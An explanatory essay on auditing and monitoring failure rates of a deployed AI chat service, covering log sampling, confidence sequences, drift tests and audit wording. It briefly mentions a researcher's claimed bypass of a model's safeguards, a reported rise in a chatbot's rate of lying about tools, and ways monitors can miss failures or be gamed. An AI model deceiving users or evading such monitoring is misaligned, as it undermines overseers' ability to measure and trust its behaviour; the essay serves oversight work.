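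Developers sometimes answer a worst-case claim with evidence from logs. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher claimed to have broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. The examples are direct evidence about whether the researcher's attack worked. The usage review could only detect successful attacks that people had already carried out, so it could have found nothing even if a working attack existed.

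Limits on what the system can do provide stronger evidence. If an assistant has no means of sending email, no input can make it send email, and an engineer can verify this without sampling any traffic. But removing the email tool does not stop the assistant from writing harmful text. For that kind of failure, the company still has to rely on how hard capable people have searched for inputs that cause it.

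## Sampling again each month and watching for change

An auditor can't draw a sample of December's requests in November, but they can arrange to sample them as they arrive. When the month ends, they have a random sample of its traffic and can certify December just as they certified November. Deming described this kind of sampling in 1975. If nobody knows how large a frame will be, the investigator can select each unit with probability *P* as it comes along. He advised sampling a shipload of ore from the conveyor belt during loading, because a sampler can reach only the exposed surface once the ore is on the ship.

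### Selecting requests on arrival

Suppose every December request has a 0.03% chance of selection. If 10,000,000 arrive, the sample will contain about 3,000, give or take 55. If *K* of the replies fail, the chance that none of them enters the sample is 0.9997 to the power *K*. This drops below 5% at 9,985 failures, so a sample with no failures gives a 95% upper limit of 9,984 failures, almost the same as November's 9,979. The auditor doesn't need to know the month's total in advance. If traffic doubles, the limit is still 9,984 failures, or a rate of 0.05%.

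This certificate needs no assumption about drift. Even if in December the service launches in Uzbekistan, an attack spreads online and the company replaces the model, the requests involved are as likely to be selected as any others.

The company must not know which requests the auditor will select until it has replied to them. Otherwise, it could send those requests to a better model. The auditor could keep a secret key, combine it with each request's identifier after the reply has gone out, and select the request if the resulting number falls in the lowest 0.03% of possible values. Publishing the key in January would let anyone check the selection.

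Pinterest has sampled its traffic daily for over a year. Dobi and colleagues draw a fixed-size sample from a stream of unknown length. The software draws a random number for each post, adjusts it for the post's weight, and keeps the posts with the smallest results.

The drawback is that the company can't issue the December certificate until December is over. On 1 December it can promise to publish a limit for the month in January, but someone deciding that day whether to rely on the service learns nothing from that promise about the weeks ahead.

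### Why an auditor can't keep checking an ordinary limit

An ordinary 95% limit assumes that the auditor fixed the sample size beforehand. Suppose they want to certify a failure rate of at most 0.1%, which takes 2,995 clean replies, but they find one failure. They could keep grading, because one failure in about 4,740 replies also gives a limit of 0.1%, as do two in 6,290 and three in 7,750. If the log's true rate is just above 0.1%, each extension is another chance to certify it wrongly:

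| Most replies the auditor will grade | Chance of a false certificate |
| --- | --- |
| 2,995 | 5.0% |
| 4,740 | 7.6% |
| 6,290 | 9.4% |
| 7,750 | 10.8% |

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated the same problem with lower limits. They generated 1,000 streams and recalculated an ordinary 90% limit as each stream grew to 1,000 observations. At any single sample size, the limit was wrong in about 10% of streams, as expected. But the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose above 10%.

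The risk of error also accumulates across separate monthly samples. If each of 12 monthly certificates has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 46%.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of limits, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them are correct. An auditor can check it after every reply and stop whenever they like. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs one for a fixed list, such as a frozen log. As in November's certificate, the only randomness is in the order of the draws.

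The auditor first spreads 100% of belief over the possible numbers of failures in the log, from zero to *N*. After each graded reply, they update these beliefs with Bayes' rule. For every possible number *K*, they then calculate

*R*(*K*) = original belief in *K* / current belief in *K*

and discard *K* if the ratio reaches 20. The largest remaining *K* is the upper limit.

This works for the same reason that a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and never borrows has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at $20 and have more than $1 on average, which fair games don't allow. For the true number of failures, the ratio behaves like the gambler's money. It starts at 1, and its expected value after the next draw equals its present value. The auditor therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever discarding the true number.

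This holds for any starting beliefs, provided the auditor chooses them before seeing the data, but poor choices give looser limits. If the auditor treats every number of failures in November's log as equally likely, 3,000 clean replies give a limit of 0.37%. If they instead concentrate their beliefs around one failure per thousand, the limit is 0.15%, and reaching 0.1% takes about 4,750 clean replies instead of 2,995. Being able to stop at any time requires this extra grading. In one of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's examples, a pollster calls people at random from a list of 1,000, of whom 650 prefer one candidate, and can stop after 123 calls. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) mentions election audits as another use, since a tight confidence sequence lets officials finish sooner.

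The method requires draws in random order from a complete list, so it works for November's log but not for December's while the month is still in progress. A sample from the first ten days of December can support a limit for only those ten days.

### How long a rise can go unnoticed

Suppose the auditor grades 100 randomly selected replies a day, and the failure rate jumps from 0.1% to 0.3%. The chance that the next 1,000 graded replies include no failure is 0.997^1,000, or 5%, so the auditor needs about 10 days to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. At 333,000 inputs a day, roughly 10,000 replies have failed by then, about 6,700 of them because of the rise.

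One failure would not show that anything had changed, because even at the old rate a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. If the auditor knows that the usual rate is 0.1% and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, they need to see at least four:

| Days since the rise | Failures needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm | Failed replies by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
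| 10 | 4 | 35% | 10,000 |
| 30 | 7 | 79% | 30,000 |
| 60 | 11 | 97% | 60,000 |

Each row assumes that the auditor checks only once. Someone who checks every day needs a higher threshold, and so a longer wait.

Grading ten times as many replies cuts these delays to a tenth. Pinterest grades between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each kind of violation, and Dobi and colleagues calculate that this can reveal weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in the average rate. They consider this the best case, because errors on neighbouring days are often correlated. They also report that much of the daily variation comes from ambiguous grading and changes in topics, which larger samples don't reduce. After an alert, they grade the same items again and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting that the rate has changed.

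### Tests for harmful change

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that raises an alarm only if a model gets worse by more than a chosen tolerance. It compares an upper limit *U* on the model's original error rate with a lower limit *L* on its average error rate since monitoring began. The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, so it stays valid however often someone checks. The alarm goes off when

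*L* > *U* + tolerance

If the average never exceeds the original rate by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most a chosen level, such as 5%.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits to one side consistently raised the error rate enough to matter, although a person would probably find those images the easiest to read. A test for any change in the data could have raised an alarm for every distortion.

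The test requires true labels, which can arrive late, and assumes that observations are independent. An auditor can make the observations independent, even if failures come in clusters, by picking one request at random from every 3,333 that arrive. The expected failure rate among the picks equals the traffic's failure rate so far.

If there is no alarm, the evidence hasn't yet shown an increase beyond the tolerance. With an original limit of 0.1% and a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, the auditor has to show that the average is above 0.2%. If the true rate is 0.3% from the first day, even an ordinary one-time test needs about 6,000 replies, or two months at 100 a day, to have a 50% chance of showing this.

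A late rise takes even longer to detect, because the test uses the average since monitoring began. If the rate is 0.1% for 60 days and then jumps to 0.3%, the average takes another 60 days to reach 0.2%. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) avoids this by testing the current error rate instead. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/*δ* steps between false alarms, where *δ* is the error level of each test. At 5% that is only 20 steps, so an auditor who starts a test every day would want a much smaller *δ*. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay is longer for smaller increases.

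### Monitoring with few labels or none

Expert verdicts are expensive, so several newer methods try to use fewer of them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a model grade many outputs and an expert grade a few. In its simplest form, their estimate is

model's average on the large set + (expert's average − model's average on the small set)

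The part in brackets corrects the model's bias, so the estimate is right on average no matter how badly the model grades. With a better grader, the estimate is more precise and the alarm goes off earlier.

In their test with a language model, the researchers introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate crossed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 using expert labels alone. Adding 15 model-graded answers per step therefore shortened the delay only modestly, from about 250 steps to about 220. The researchers also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most of their experiments, so a stricter monitor would be slower. The absence of an alarm means the same thing here as it does in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

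*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses no new labels. It tracks how often the model is uncertain about its answers and converts this into a lower bound on the error rate. The method works even if the model keeps changing, but it assumes that any increase in the share of uncertain correct answers since the original labelled data is no larger than the share of answers that are confident and wrong. Nobody can check this without labels. In Zhang and colleagues' image test, the method raised no alarm although the error rate had crossed the limit. For a chat service, no alarm could mean that the replies are fine or that the model is confidently wrong, for example because it still recommends a painkiller that a regulator has withdrawn.

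Many companies monitor only whether the inputs have changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that practitioners use measures of input change as proxies for performance, even though the two are only weakly correlated. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), a detector that monitored changes inside the model flagged 59% of time windows from a new kind of radio channel that barely affected accuracy. It also missed a loss of accuracy when the receiver moved faster. An alarm from such a detector is a reason to grade more replies, but the absence of one isn't evidence that the failure rate has held steady.

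A monitor can also ignore the overall rate by design. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) checks each month whether defaults fall on the loans that a bank's model scored as risky. It takes the month's number of defaults as given, so a recession that doubles defaults does not by itself cause an alarm. This design is useful for judging the model's scores, but an auditor of failure rates needs to know about the doubling.

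A monitor's guarantee against false alarms holds only if its assumptions are true. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a monitor that looks for departures from exchangeability. On artificial data that were exchangeable, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On real data such as weather and electricity records, with no errors added, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, although its nominal 5% error level would allow about 7. The monitored system also changed how it learned in response to alarms, which in the worst case greatly increased its errors. Han and Qu advise running any such monitor first on data with no change to detect. An auditor could use a past month that a large sample has shown to be stable.

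### Predicting from a year of certificates

Monthly samples also let the auditor estimate how much the failure rate varies between months, which a single month's sample can't do. Suppose the auditor grades 30,000 replies in each of 12 months, and the measured rates average 0.10% with a standard deviation of 0.053 percentage points. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.018 points. Subtracting the sampling variance from the total variance leaves a standard deviation between months of about √(0.053² − 0.018²), or 0.05 points.

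If the monthly rates are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard 95% upper limit for the next month is

average + *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*m*)

Here *m* is the number of months, *s* is the standard deviation of the measured rates, and *t* is a multiplier that allows for the uncertainty in *s*. For 12 months, *t* is 1.80, so the limit is about 0.20%. With three months and the same *s*, *t* would be 2.92 and the limit 0.28%.

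Twelve months is a short record for estimating variation. Even if the bell curve assumption is correct, a standard deviation of 0.053 estimated from 12 months is compatible with a true value between about 0.04 and 0.09. The multiplier accounts for this uncertainty, but not for rates that are usually low and occasionally very high, as failure rates may well be.

An auditor can avoid assuming that monthly rates follow a bell curve by assuming only that the months are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their rates is equally likely. The chance that next month's rate exceeds all of the past 12 is then at most 1 in 13, so the highest of those 12 rates is an upper limit on next month's rate with 92% confidence. Reaching 95% would take 19 months of past data. The auditor also has to allow for sampling error in each month's rate.

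Neither method covers a kind of change that didn't happen during the year. An event that happens on average once in 36 months has a 71% chance of being absent from any given 12 months. If the company used one model all year, the record doesn't show how replacing it would affect the traffic. That effect can be large. ChatGPT's rate of lying about tools, for example, tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Statistics can't fill that gap, as Deming argued about forecasts in general, so the auditor has to ask the engineers what they plan to change.

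### Control charts

Factories have used control charts to watch for change since the 1920s. A control chart plots each period's result against the usual average, with limits typically three standard deviations on either side. For a usual failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 graded replies a month, the upper limit based on sampling error alone is 0.27%, so nine or more failures count as a signal of change. If the rate hadn't changed, that signal would appear by chance in about one month in 260. If the rate tripled, there would be a 46% chance of no signal in the first month.

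In a 1972 report to a company's management, Deming distinguished common causes of trouble, which are built into the system and affect everyone working in it, from special causes, such as one badly adjusted machine. He explained that the charts show workers when to look for a special cause and when to leave the process alone. Deming called confusing the two one of management's most costly mistakes, because reacting to ordinary variation can make a product more variable. A company would make this mistake if it rewrote its system prompt whenever a month had five failures instead of three.

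The auditor must decide how much variation is ordinary. If monthly rates normally vary by 0.05 percentage points, limits based on sampling error alone will raise too many alarms. Limits based on past months avoid this but make the chart slower to show a real change. A year without an alarm supports treating the process as stable enough to forecast, as long as the samples were large enough to reveal changes that matter.

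### When a forecast should expire

November's certificate remains valid because November's log will not change. But a forecast based on the certificate should have an end date, and the auditor should also name the events that would end the forecast sooner.

A fixed date is the simplest rule and the only one that works when nobody notices a change. The auditor can set the date by checking how many months ahead past forecasts stayed accurate. If there are no past forecasts to check, one month is a cautious choice.

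A new model or system prompt should end the forecast immediately. Garcia-Lorite and Merino say that their measurements of a model's behaviour hold only for the model, prompt and settings they tested. A company that edits its prompt every week may find this rule too strict. It could agree with the auditor beforehand on which edits are minor, then grade a fresh sample after each minor edit. A new version of the grader can change the measured rate even when the service stays the same. Dobi and colleagues insist on checking the grader against expert labels after every update.

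To allow for a new market, the auditor could include a margin of 0.1 percentage points in the forecast for kinds of input missing from the log, and have the forecast expire when those inputs exceed 0.1% of traffic. The company can count languages, countries and business customers every day without grading any replies.

An alarm from a test for harmful change should also end the forecast, because it is direct evidence that the failure rate has risen. A drift alarm based on inputs alone is weaker evidence, so it should instead trigger a fresh random sample, say 3,000 replies within two days. The forecast should lapse if that sample shows a rise in the failure rate or if nobody grades it in time. If every drift alarm ended the forecast, the company would soon have no forecast or would start ignoring the alarms.

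## How auditors can word the narrower claim

Financial auditors also examine past records for readers who care about the future, and they have standard wording for doing so. The closest precedent is the audit of a company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate, such as a rule that a second person must approve every large payment. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* governs these audits for American public companies. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were effective as of a specified date, usually the end of the financial year. The report must also warn that projecting the opinion to future periods is risky, since controls "may become inadequate because of changes in conditions" or people may follow them less closely.

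Even for an opinion about one date, the auditor has to show that the controls had worked for long enough beforehand. The auditor must also ask about changes between that date and the date of the report. If a later event has a material effect on the controls, the report has to describe it or direct readers to management's description. Similarly, an auditor who learns before signing November's certificate that the company replaced the model on 1 December should mention this, even though the change doesn't affect the claim about November.

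### Extending a mid-year test

Auditors often test controls before the year ends. If they test one in September for an opinion dated 31 December, the PCAOB requires them to decide what more they need to know about the last three months. That depends on the control and how it performed, how strong the September evidence was, how much time remains and whether the controls may have changed significantly. If the risk is low, asking management may be enough.

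By the time the auditor signs, 31 December has passed and the evidence from all three months exists, so this procedure, called a roll-forward, isn't a forecast. An auditor of AI logs can roll November's result forward in the same way, by sampling December's traffic once it has arrived. A clean sample of 1,000 would give a 95% limit of about 0.3% for December. Asking management would be a poor substitute, because managers know whether they replaced the model but may not know that users have started asking different questions.

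### Automated controls that have not changed

Fatigue and carelessness don't cause errors in a program that calculates interest. The PCAOB therefore allows auditors to test such a control once and rely on the result in later years, which it calls benchmarking, if they verify that the control has not changed. The company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations must also be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them.

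Benchmarking would not be enough to extend November's certificate to December, even if the company published a hash of the model file each month and proved that the same model was still running. Under the PCAOB's conditions, the auditor must also consider the data that a program depends on, such as a table of interest rates, and must test the program again after a time. A change in the inputs is one reason for a new test. In the standard's example, a control designed for a file that contains only positive amounts stops being effective when negative amounts start to appear, although nobody has edited the program.

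An auditor can list the kinds of number that an interest program might receive and test each one. Nobody can do this for a chat service, because almost every conversation is slightly different. The certificate also gives a limit on a rate, and that rate can rise without any change to the model if the mix of traffic changes, as in the earlier example with coding and health questions. Assuming an unchanged model file is useful in a forecast because it rules out one cause of drift, but the other causes remain.

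Benchmarking suits some of the simpler software around a model. If a permission check stops the assistant from sending email no matter what the user writes, the auditor can test the check once and then verify each month that its code and settings haven't changed.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 20 October 2023 sets the rules for these audits. It requires each audit to begin where the last one ended, so that no period goes unexamined, although some platforms had asked for audits of a single point in time. If a company broke an obligation for only part of the period, the auditor must record that.

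Under the rules, sampling is a way to learn about the audited period. A sample should minimise the risk that the auditor reaches a different conclusion than they would from examining all the evidence. Deming used the same comparison with a complete count to define an enumerative question. The version in force, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), says the sample should represent the whole period and, where appropriate, reflect changes in the service and its surroundings, features of its algorithms such as personalisation, and groups such as minors. The company may not interfere with the selection, and the auditor must justify the sample's size and method. An introductory passage suggests giving a margin of error, but the rules don't set a confidence level. They call for a "reasonable level of assurance", defined as high but not absolute.

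BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers the social network X from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. Its limitations section notes that digital services "can change quickly and significantly" and warns that projections to future periods carry a risk that X's compliance "may become inadequate because of changes in conditions", the same phrase as in the American standard. The audit template also has a field for notable changes to the audited systems during the period. BDO answered that there were none, which is surprising for a large social network over ten months. Readers judging whether the findings still apply would learn more from a dated list of changes than from the general warning.

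An AI audit should use different words for "failed" and "not examined". BDO's overall opinion in its audit of X was "Negative", which is easy to misread. Under the Commission's rules, a negative conclusion means that the company did not comply with an obligation. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion, the report has to explain why. BDO considered 75 obligations. It could not assess 10 of them because the Commission was already investigating them. For another 14, no relevant event had occurred, so BDO examined the design of X's processes but not how they worked in practice. The other 51 were positive or positive with comments. BDO says the overall opinion would have been "Positive with comments" without the 10 obligations under investigation.

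### Samples of 25 and 60

The accounting firm EY audited Google's app store, Google Play, under the same law. The audit report (Google, 2025) explains how EY chose its sample sizes. When EY had evidence from several controls or other tests, it sampled 10% of the cases, but at least 5 and at most 25. When it had only one control to test, or relied entirely on direct tests of compliance, it either enlarged the sample, for instance to 60, or did more work. An error rate above 5% counted as material.

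If the sampled items were random draws from a large population, 60 clean items would give a 95% upper limit of 4.9% on the error rate, just below EY's 5% threshold. A clean sample of 25 would give 11.3%, so EY would need its other evidence to conclude that the rate was below 5%. When EY found one error that it judged to be random in a sample of 25, it tested at least 15 more items. One error in 40 also gives a limit of 11.3%, but allowing extra draws makes the test easier to pass. A population with 11.3% errors would pass a single test of 25 about 5% of the time, and 7.6% of the time if one error led to 15 more draws.

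These sample sizes may be adequate for checking whether a platform sends receipts for complaints, but they are far too small to detect rare failures in a chat service. If 25 replies sampled from November's log were all clean, the log could still contain more than a million failures. A reader can work this out only if the auditor publishes the sample size. BDO's appendix on sampling explains terms such as "inspection" but gives no sample sizes, and refers readers to its findings on each obligation for details.

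### Standards for forecasts

Accountants treat the examination of a forecast as a separate job. ISAE 3400, an international standard for this work, distinguishes a forecast, which uses management's best estimates, from a projection, which includes hypothetical assumptions, such as the opening of a new factory. Management must disclose the assumptions in both cases. The auditor reports whether anything has come to their attention that makes the assumptions an unreasonable basis for the forecast, and whether management prepared the figures properly from those assumptions, but does not vouch for the predicted figures. The auditor also warns in the report that actual results are likely to differ and that the difference may be material.

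The PCAOB's warning about future periods would read the same for almost any company, whereas a list of assumptions has to be specific. Somebody can check whether "the company will not replace the model in December" is true, but "conditions may change" can't turn out to be false. A forecast of AI failure rates should therefore follow the ISAE 3400 approach and show the arithmetic separately from the assumptions. An auditor can then verify that a December limit follows from November's limit and three stated assumptions without being sure that all three will hold.

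### A model statement

Suppose the chat service also received 2,500,000 inputs through its programming interface in November and kept them in a separate log that the auditor did not see. Users had also deleted about 40,000 inputs before the company froze the chat log. With invented names for the software, the auditor's statement could read as follows:

> With 95% confidence, at most 9,979 (about 0.1%) of the 10,000,000 inputs in the chat log for 1–30 November 2026 received a reply that the grader marks as a failure. The auditor drew 3,000 inputs at random from the frozen log, and the grader marked none of the replies as failures. Model 4.1 with system prompt 17 produced every reply, and Grader 2.0 graded the sample using the instructions in the appendix. The log excludes 2,500,000 inputs from the programming interface and about 40,000 that users deleted, and the auditor did not examine these.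 With the same confidence, at most 0.35% of chat inputs from 1 to 31 December 2026 will receive a reply that the grader marks as a failure, provided that (1) the company does not change the model, system prompt or tools; (2) for the kinds of input in November's log, the failure rate is at most 2.5 times its November level; and (3) other kinds of input, including new attacks, make up at most 0.1% of the traffic. The 95% does not include the risk that an assumption is false. The forecast expires on 31 December, or earlier if the auditor learns that an assumption no longer holds. The auditor did not estimate the failure rate for any particular group of users or test how easily an attacker could cause a failure. Neither limit counts bad replies that the grader does not mark, and in its last test against expert labels, the grader caught 80% of bad replies.

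Familiar kinds of input contribute at most 0.25% to the forecast's 0.35%, which is 2.5 times November's 0.1%. New kinds contribute at most the other 0.1%, even if every such input fails. If all three assumptions hold, the forecast can be wrong only if November's limit was too low, so the forecast keeps the 95% confidence.

The figure of 2.5 is the largest effect of changed traffic in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT. One service over a few months is weak evidence for the second assumption. A reader who finds that assumption too optimistic can replace 2.5 with 5 and get a limit of 0.6%, but only if the auditor reports more than the final figure of 0.35%.

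The company can check the first assumption from its own records. Checking the second requires graded replies from December. The company can partly check the third by counting new kinds of input, but a new attack may look like an ordinary message. The statement should name the person responsible for each check, because the early expiry is useless unless someone does the checks.

The exclusions need numbers because their size affects how much the certificate matters. "Some traffic was excluded" could mean 40,000 inputs or 2,500,000, which is about a fifth of everything the service handled. Readers also need the grader's catch rate to turn the limit on marked replies into a limit on bad ones.

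### Four overclaims

A company will probably want something shorter for its website. Short versions can be accurate, but these four go beyond the evidence or leave out what a reader needs to interpret it:

| Overclaim | Short version that the audit supports |
| --- | --- |
| "99.9% safe" | "With 95% confidence, our grader would mark at most 0.1% of November's logged chat replies as failures." |
| "Fails less than once in 1,000 uses" | "With 95% confidence, our grader would mark fewer than one in 1,000 of November's logged chat replies as failures." |
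| "Certified for deployment" | "An auditor certified a limit on failures in November's chat log. We decided to keep the service running." |
| "No failures found" | "Our grader marked none of 3,000 random replies from November's chat log. With 95% confidence, it would mark at most 9,979 of all 10,000,000." |

An auditor who writes "99.9% safe" presents a count of replies as a property of the system. The grader looked for particular failures, and a reply without any of them may still be unsafe in some other way. The percentage also counts a trivial failure the same as one that leads to somebody's death, and it doesn't show how many people may be affected. If 500,000 people each sent 20 inputs in November, the 9,979 possible failures could have reached 9,979 different people, or about 2% of users.

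"Fails less than once in 1,000 uses" gives the right number for November, but the present tense extends the claim to December, so it depends on assumptions that the company has not stated. "Uses" is also ambiguous, since the failure rate per conversation can be several times the rate per reply.

"Certified for deployment" presents the auditor's evidence as a decision to deploy. A company deciding whether to keep a service running has to weigh its benefits, the harm that failures could do and the available alternatives, none of which the auditor measured. The short version makes clear that the decision was the company's, and it does not imply that the certificate covers other deployments, such as a launch in a new country. BDO similarly states that its report is solely for X, the Commission and the national regulator to use in assessing compliance with the listed obligations.

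"No failures found" is true but leaves out the sample size. An auditor could write the same words after a clean sample of only 30, where the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 9.5%. The PCAOB does not let auditors of internal controls report that they noted no deficiencies less serious than a material weakness, since readers could take this as assurance that none exist. These audits look for material weaknesses, the most serious kind of deficiency, and are not designed to find every lesser one. An auditor with a random sample, however, can calculate how many failures the sample may have missed, and can make the claim informative by including that number.

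### Do readers notice the caveats?

Readers may skip careful wording. Kotak and Moore's experiment gives this some support, since participants still trusted election polls too much after seeing the polls' track record. The experiment was about polls rather than audit reports, but it gives reason to doubt that a paragraph near the end of a statement will correct a misleading headline.

The caveats in Digital Services Act audits are also easy to skip because they are so alike. EY's report on Google Play and BDO's report on X contain the same phrase about changes in conditions. The two firms used nearly the same warning for an app store and a social network, so readers learn little from it about the particular risks of either.

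At least one expert reader noticed the limitations. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel reviewed most of the reports that 19 companies published at the end of 2024. EY's audit of YouTube included a paragraph saying that EY gave no assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of algorithmic systems, which Holznagel calls a "white flag". EY's reason was that algorithms may not always work as intended, which he argues should have led the auditors to investigate further. EY's 2025 report on Google Play has a nearly identical paragraph, so his criticism applies there too.

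Holznagel also objects to what the auditors left out. EY didn't reach conclusions on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, and KPMG skipped six in its audit of TikTok, because the Commission was investigating them. He finds no legal basis for this and points out that an audit may matter most for these obligations. FTI Consulting, which audited X in that first round, examined X's handling of systemic risks despite an open investigation and reported shortcomings. BDO, which did the next audit, did not assess the main provisions on those risks.

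Narrower claims carry a serious risk, because an auditor can make any claim true by excluding whatever might contradict it. A certificate for the chat service that left out banned accounts, conversations with attachments and every language except English could be accurate yet omit the traffic most likely to fail. Disclosing the exclusions is not enough to justify them. The auditor should also explain the reason for each one and say whether anyone else has examined the excluded traffic. If the company refused access to a large part of that traffic, the auditor should say so next to the main claim.

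Auditors can partly guard against inattentive reading by putting the date and frame in the same sentence as the number. A journalist who quotes only "at most 0.1% of the replies in November's chat log" still includes both, but they are lost if the report says "a failure rate of 0.1%" and adds the caveat three pages later. The PCAOB has a similar concern about what readers notice. When an auditor can't give an opinion because the company restricted the audit, the PCAOB doesn't allow the report to list the procedures the auditor performed, since the list "might overshadow the disclaimer."

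EY's agreement with Google bars Google from quoting any part of the report in documents for selling securities without EY's written consent. An auditor of AI logs could similarly require by contract that any advertisement mentioning the certificate include the period and the frame. The reports and criticism don't show how often readers overlook such details, so an auditor could also test a draft by asking a few likely readers what they can conclude from it about December.

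### Is a claim about the past any use?

A manager who must decide on 1 December whether to release a new model may object that a certificate for November does not address that decision. The objection is largely correct, because the certificate covers the old model's replies and no wording can extend it to the new one. If the manager has no other evidence, the auditor should say that the log does not support a failure rate for the new model.

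Besides informing release decisions, an audit can check whether a company met its obligations in a past period. Suppose the company had promised its business customers that at most 0.2% of replies would fail in any month. November's clean sample shows, with 95% confidence, that the company kept this promise as measured by the grader. Eleven or more failures in the 3,000 replies would have shown that the company broke the promise, and customers could have claimed compensation without relying on a prediction about future traffic. The Digital Services Act's audits are also meant to hold companies accountable for past periods, which is why the Commission wanted no gaps between the periods audited.

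A claim about the past can also expose a bad forecast. In January, the auditor can draw 3,000 inputs from December's log and compare the result with the forecast of at most 0.35%:

| Failures in December's sample | Conclusion about the forecast, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | December's rate was within the limit |
| 5 to 16 | The sample does not settle it |
| 17 or more | December's rate was above the limit |

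The middle range is wide, so a company that wants its forecasts tested properly has to pay for larger samples. If a forecast fails, the auditor can check which assumption was wrong, but only because the statement listed them. If the statement had said only "99.9% safe", a company with 20 failures in its December sample could argue that it had meant November, or a different kind of failure.

Past results can also contribute to a release decision alongside other evidence. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first Digital Services Act audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They argue that the auditors' methods come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will usually work tomorrow unless somebody changes it. Platforms whose algorithms respond to their users are less stable. They propose that auditors simulate users and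 record how the system responds to their inputs.

For the chat service, auditors could run such tests on the new model before release and include inputs that November's log lacks, such as questions in Uzbek. As with any test set, the failure rate on these tests would not be the rate in real traffic. The manager would have the old model's measured failure rate on real inputs and the new model's test results on chosen inputs, and would need to state an assumption connecting them.

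Solarova and colleagues also warn auditors against relying on a platform's description of itself. They cite a study in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented. A company's assurance that it has not changed its model needs checking for the same reason. The auditor can compare the hash of the model file, the text of the system prompt and the list of available tools with those in November's statement.
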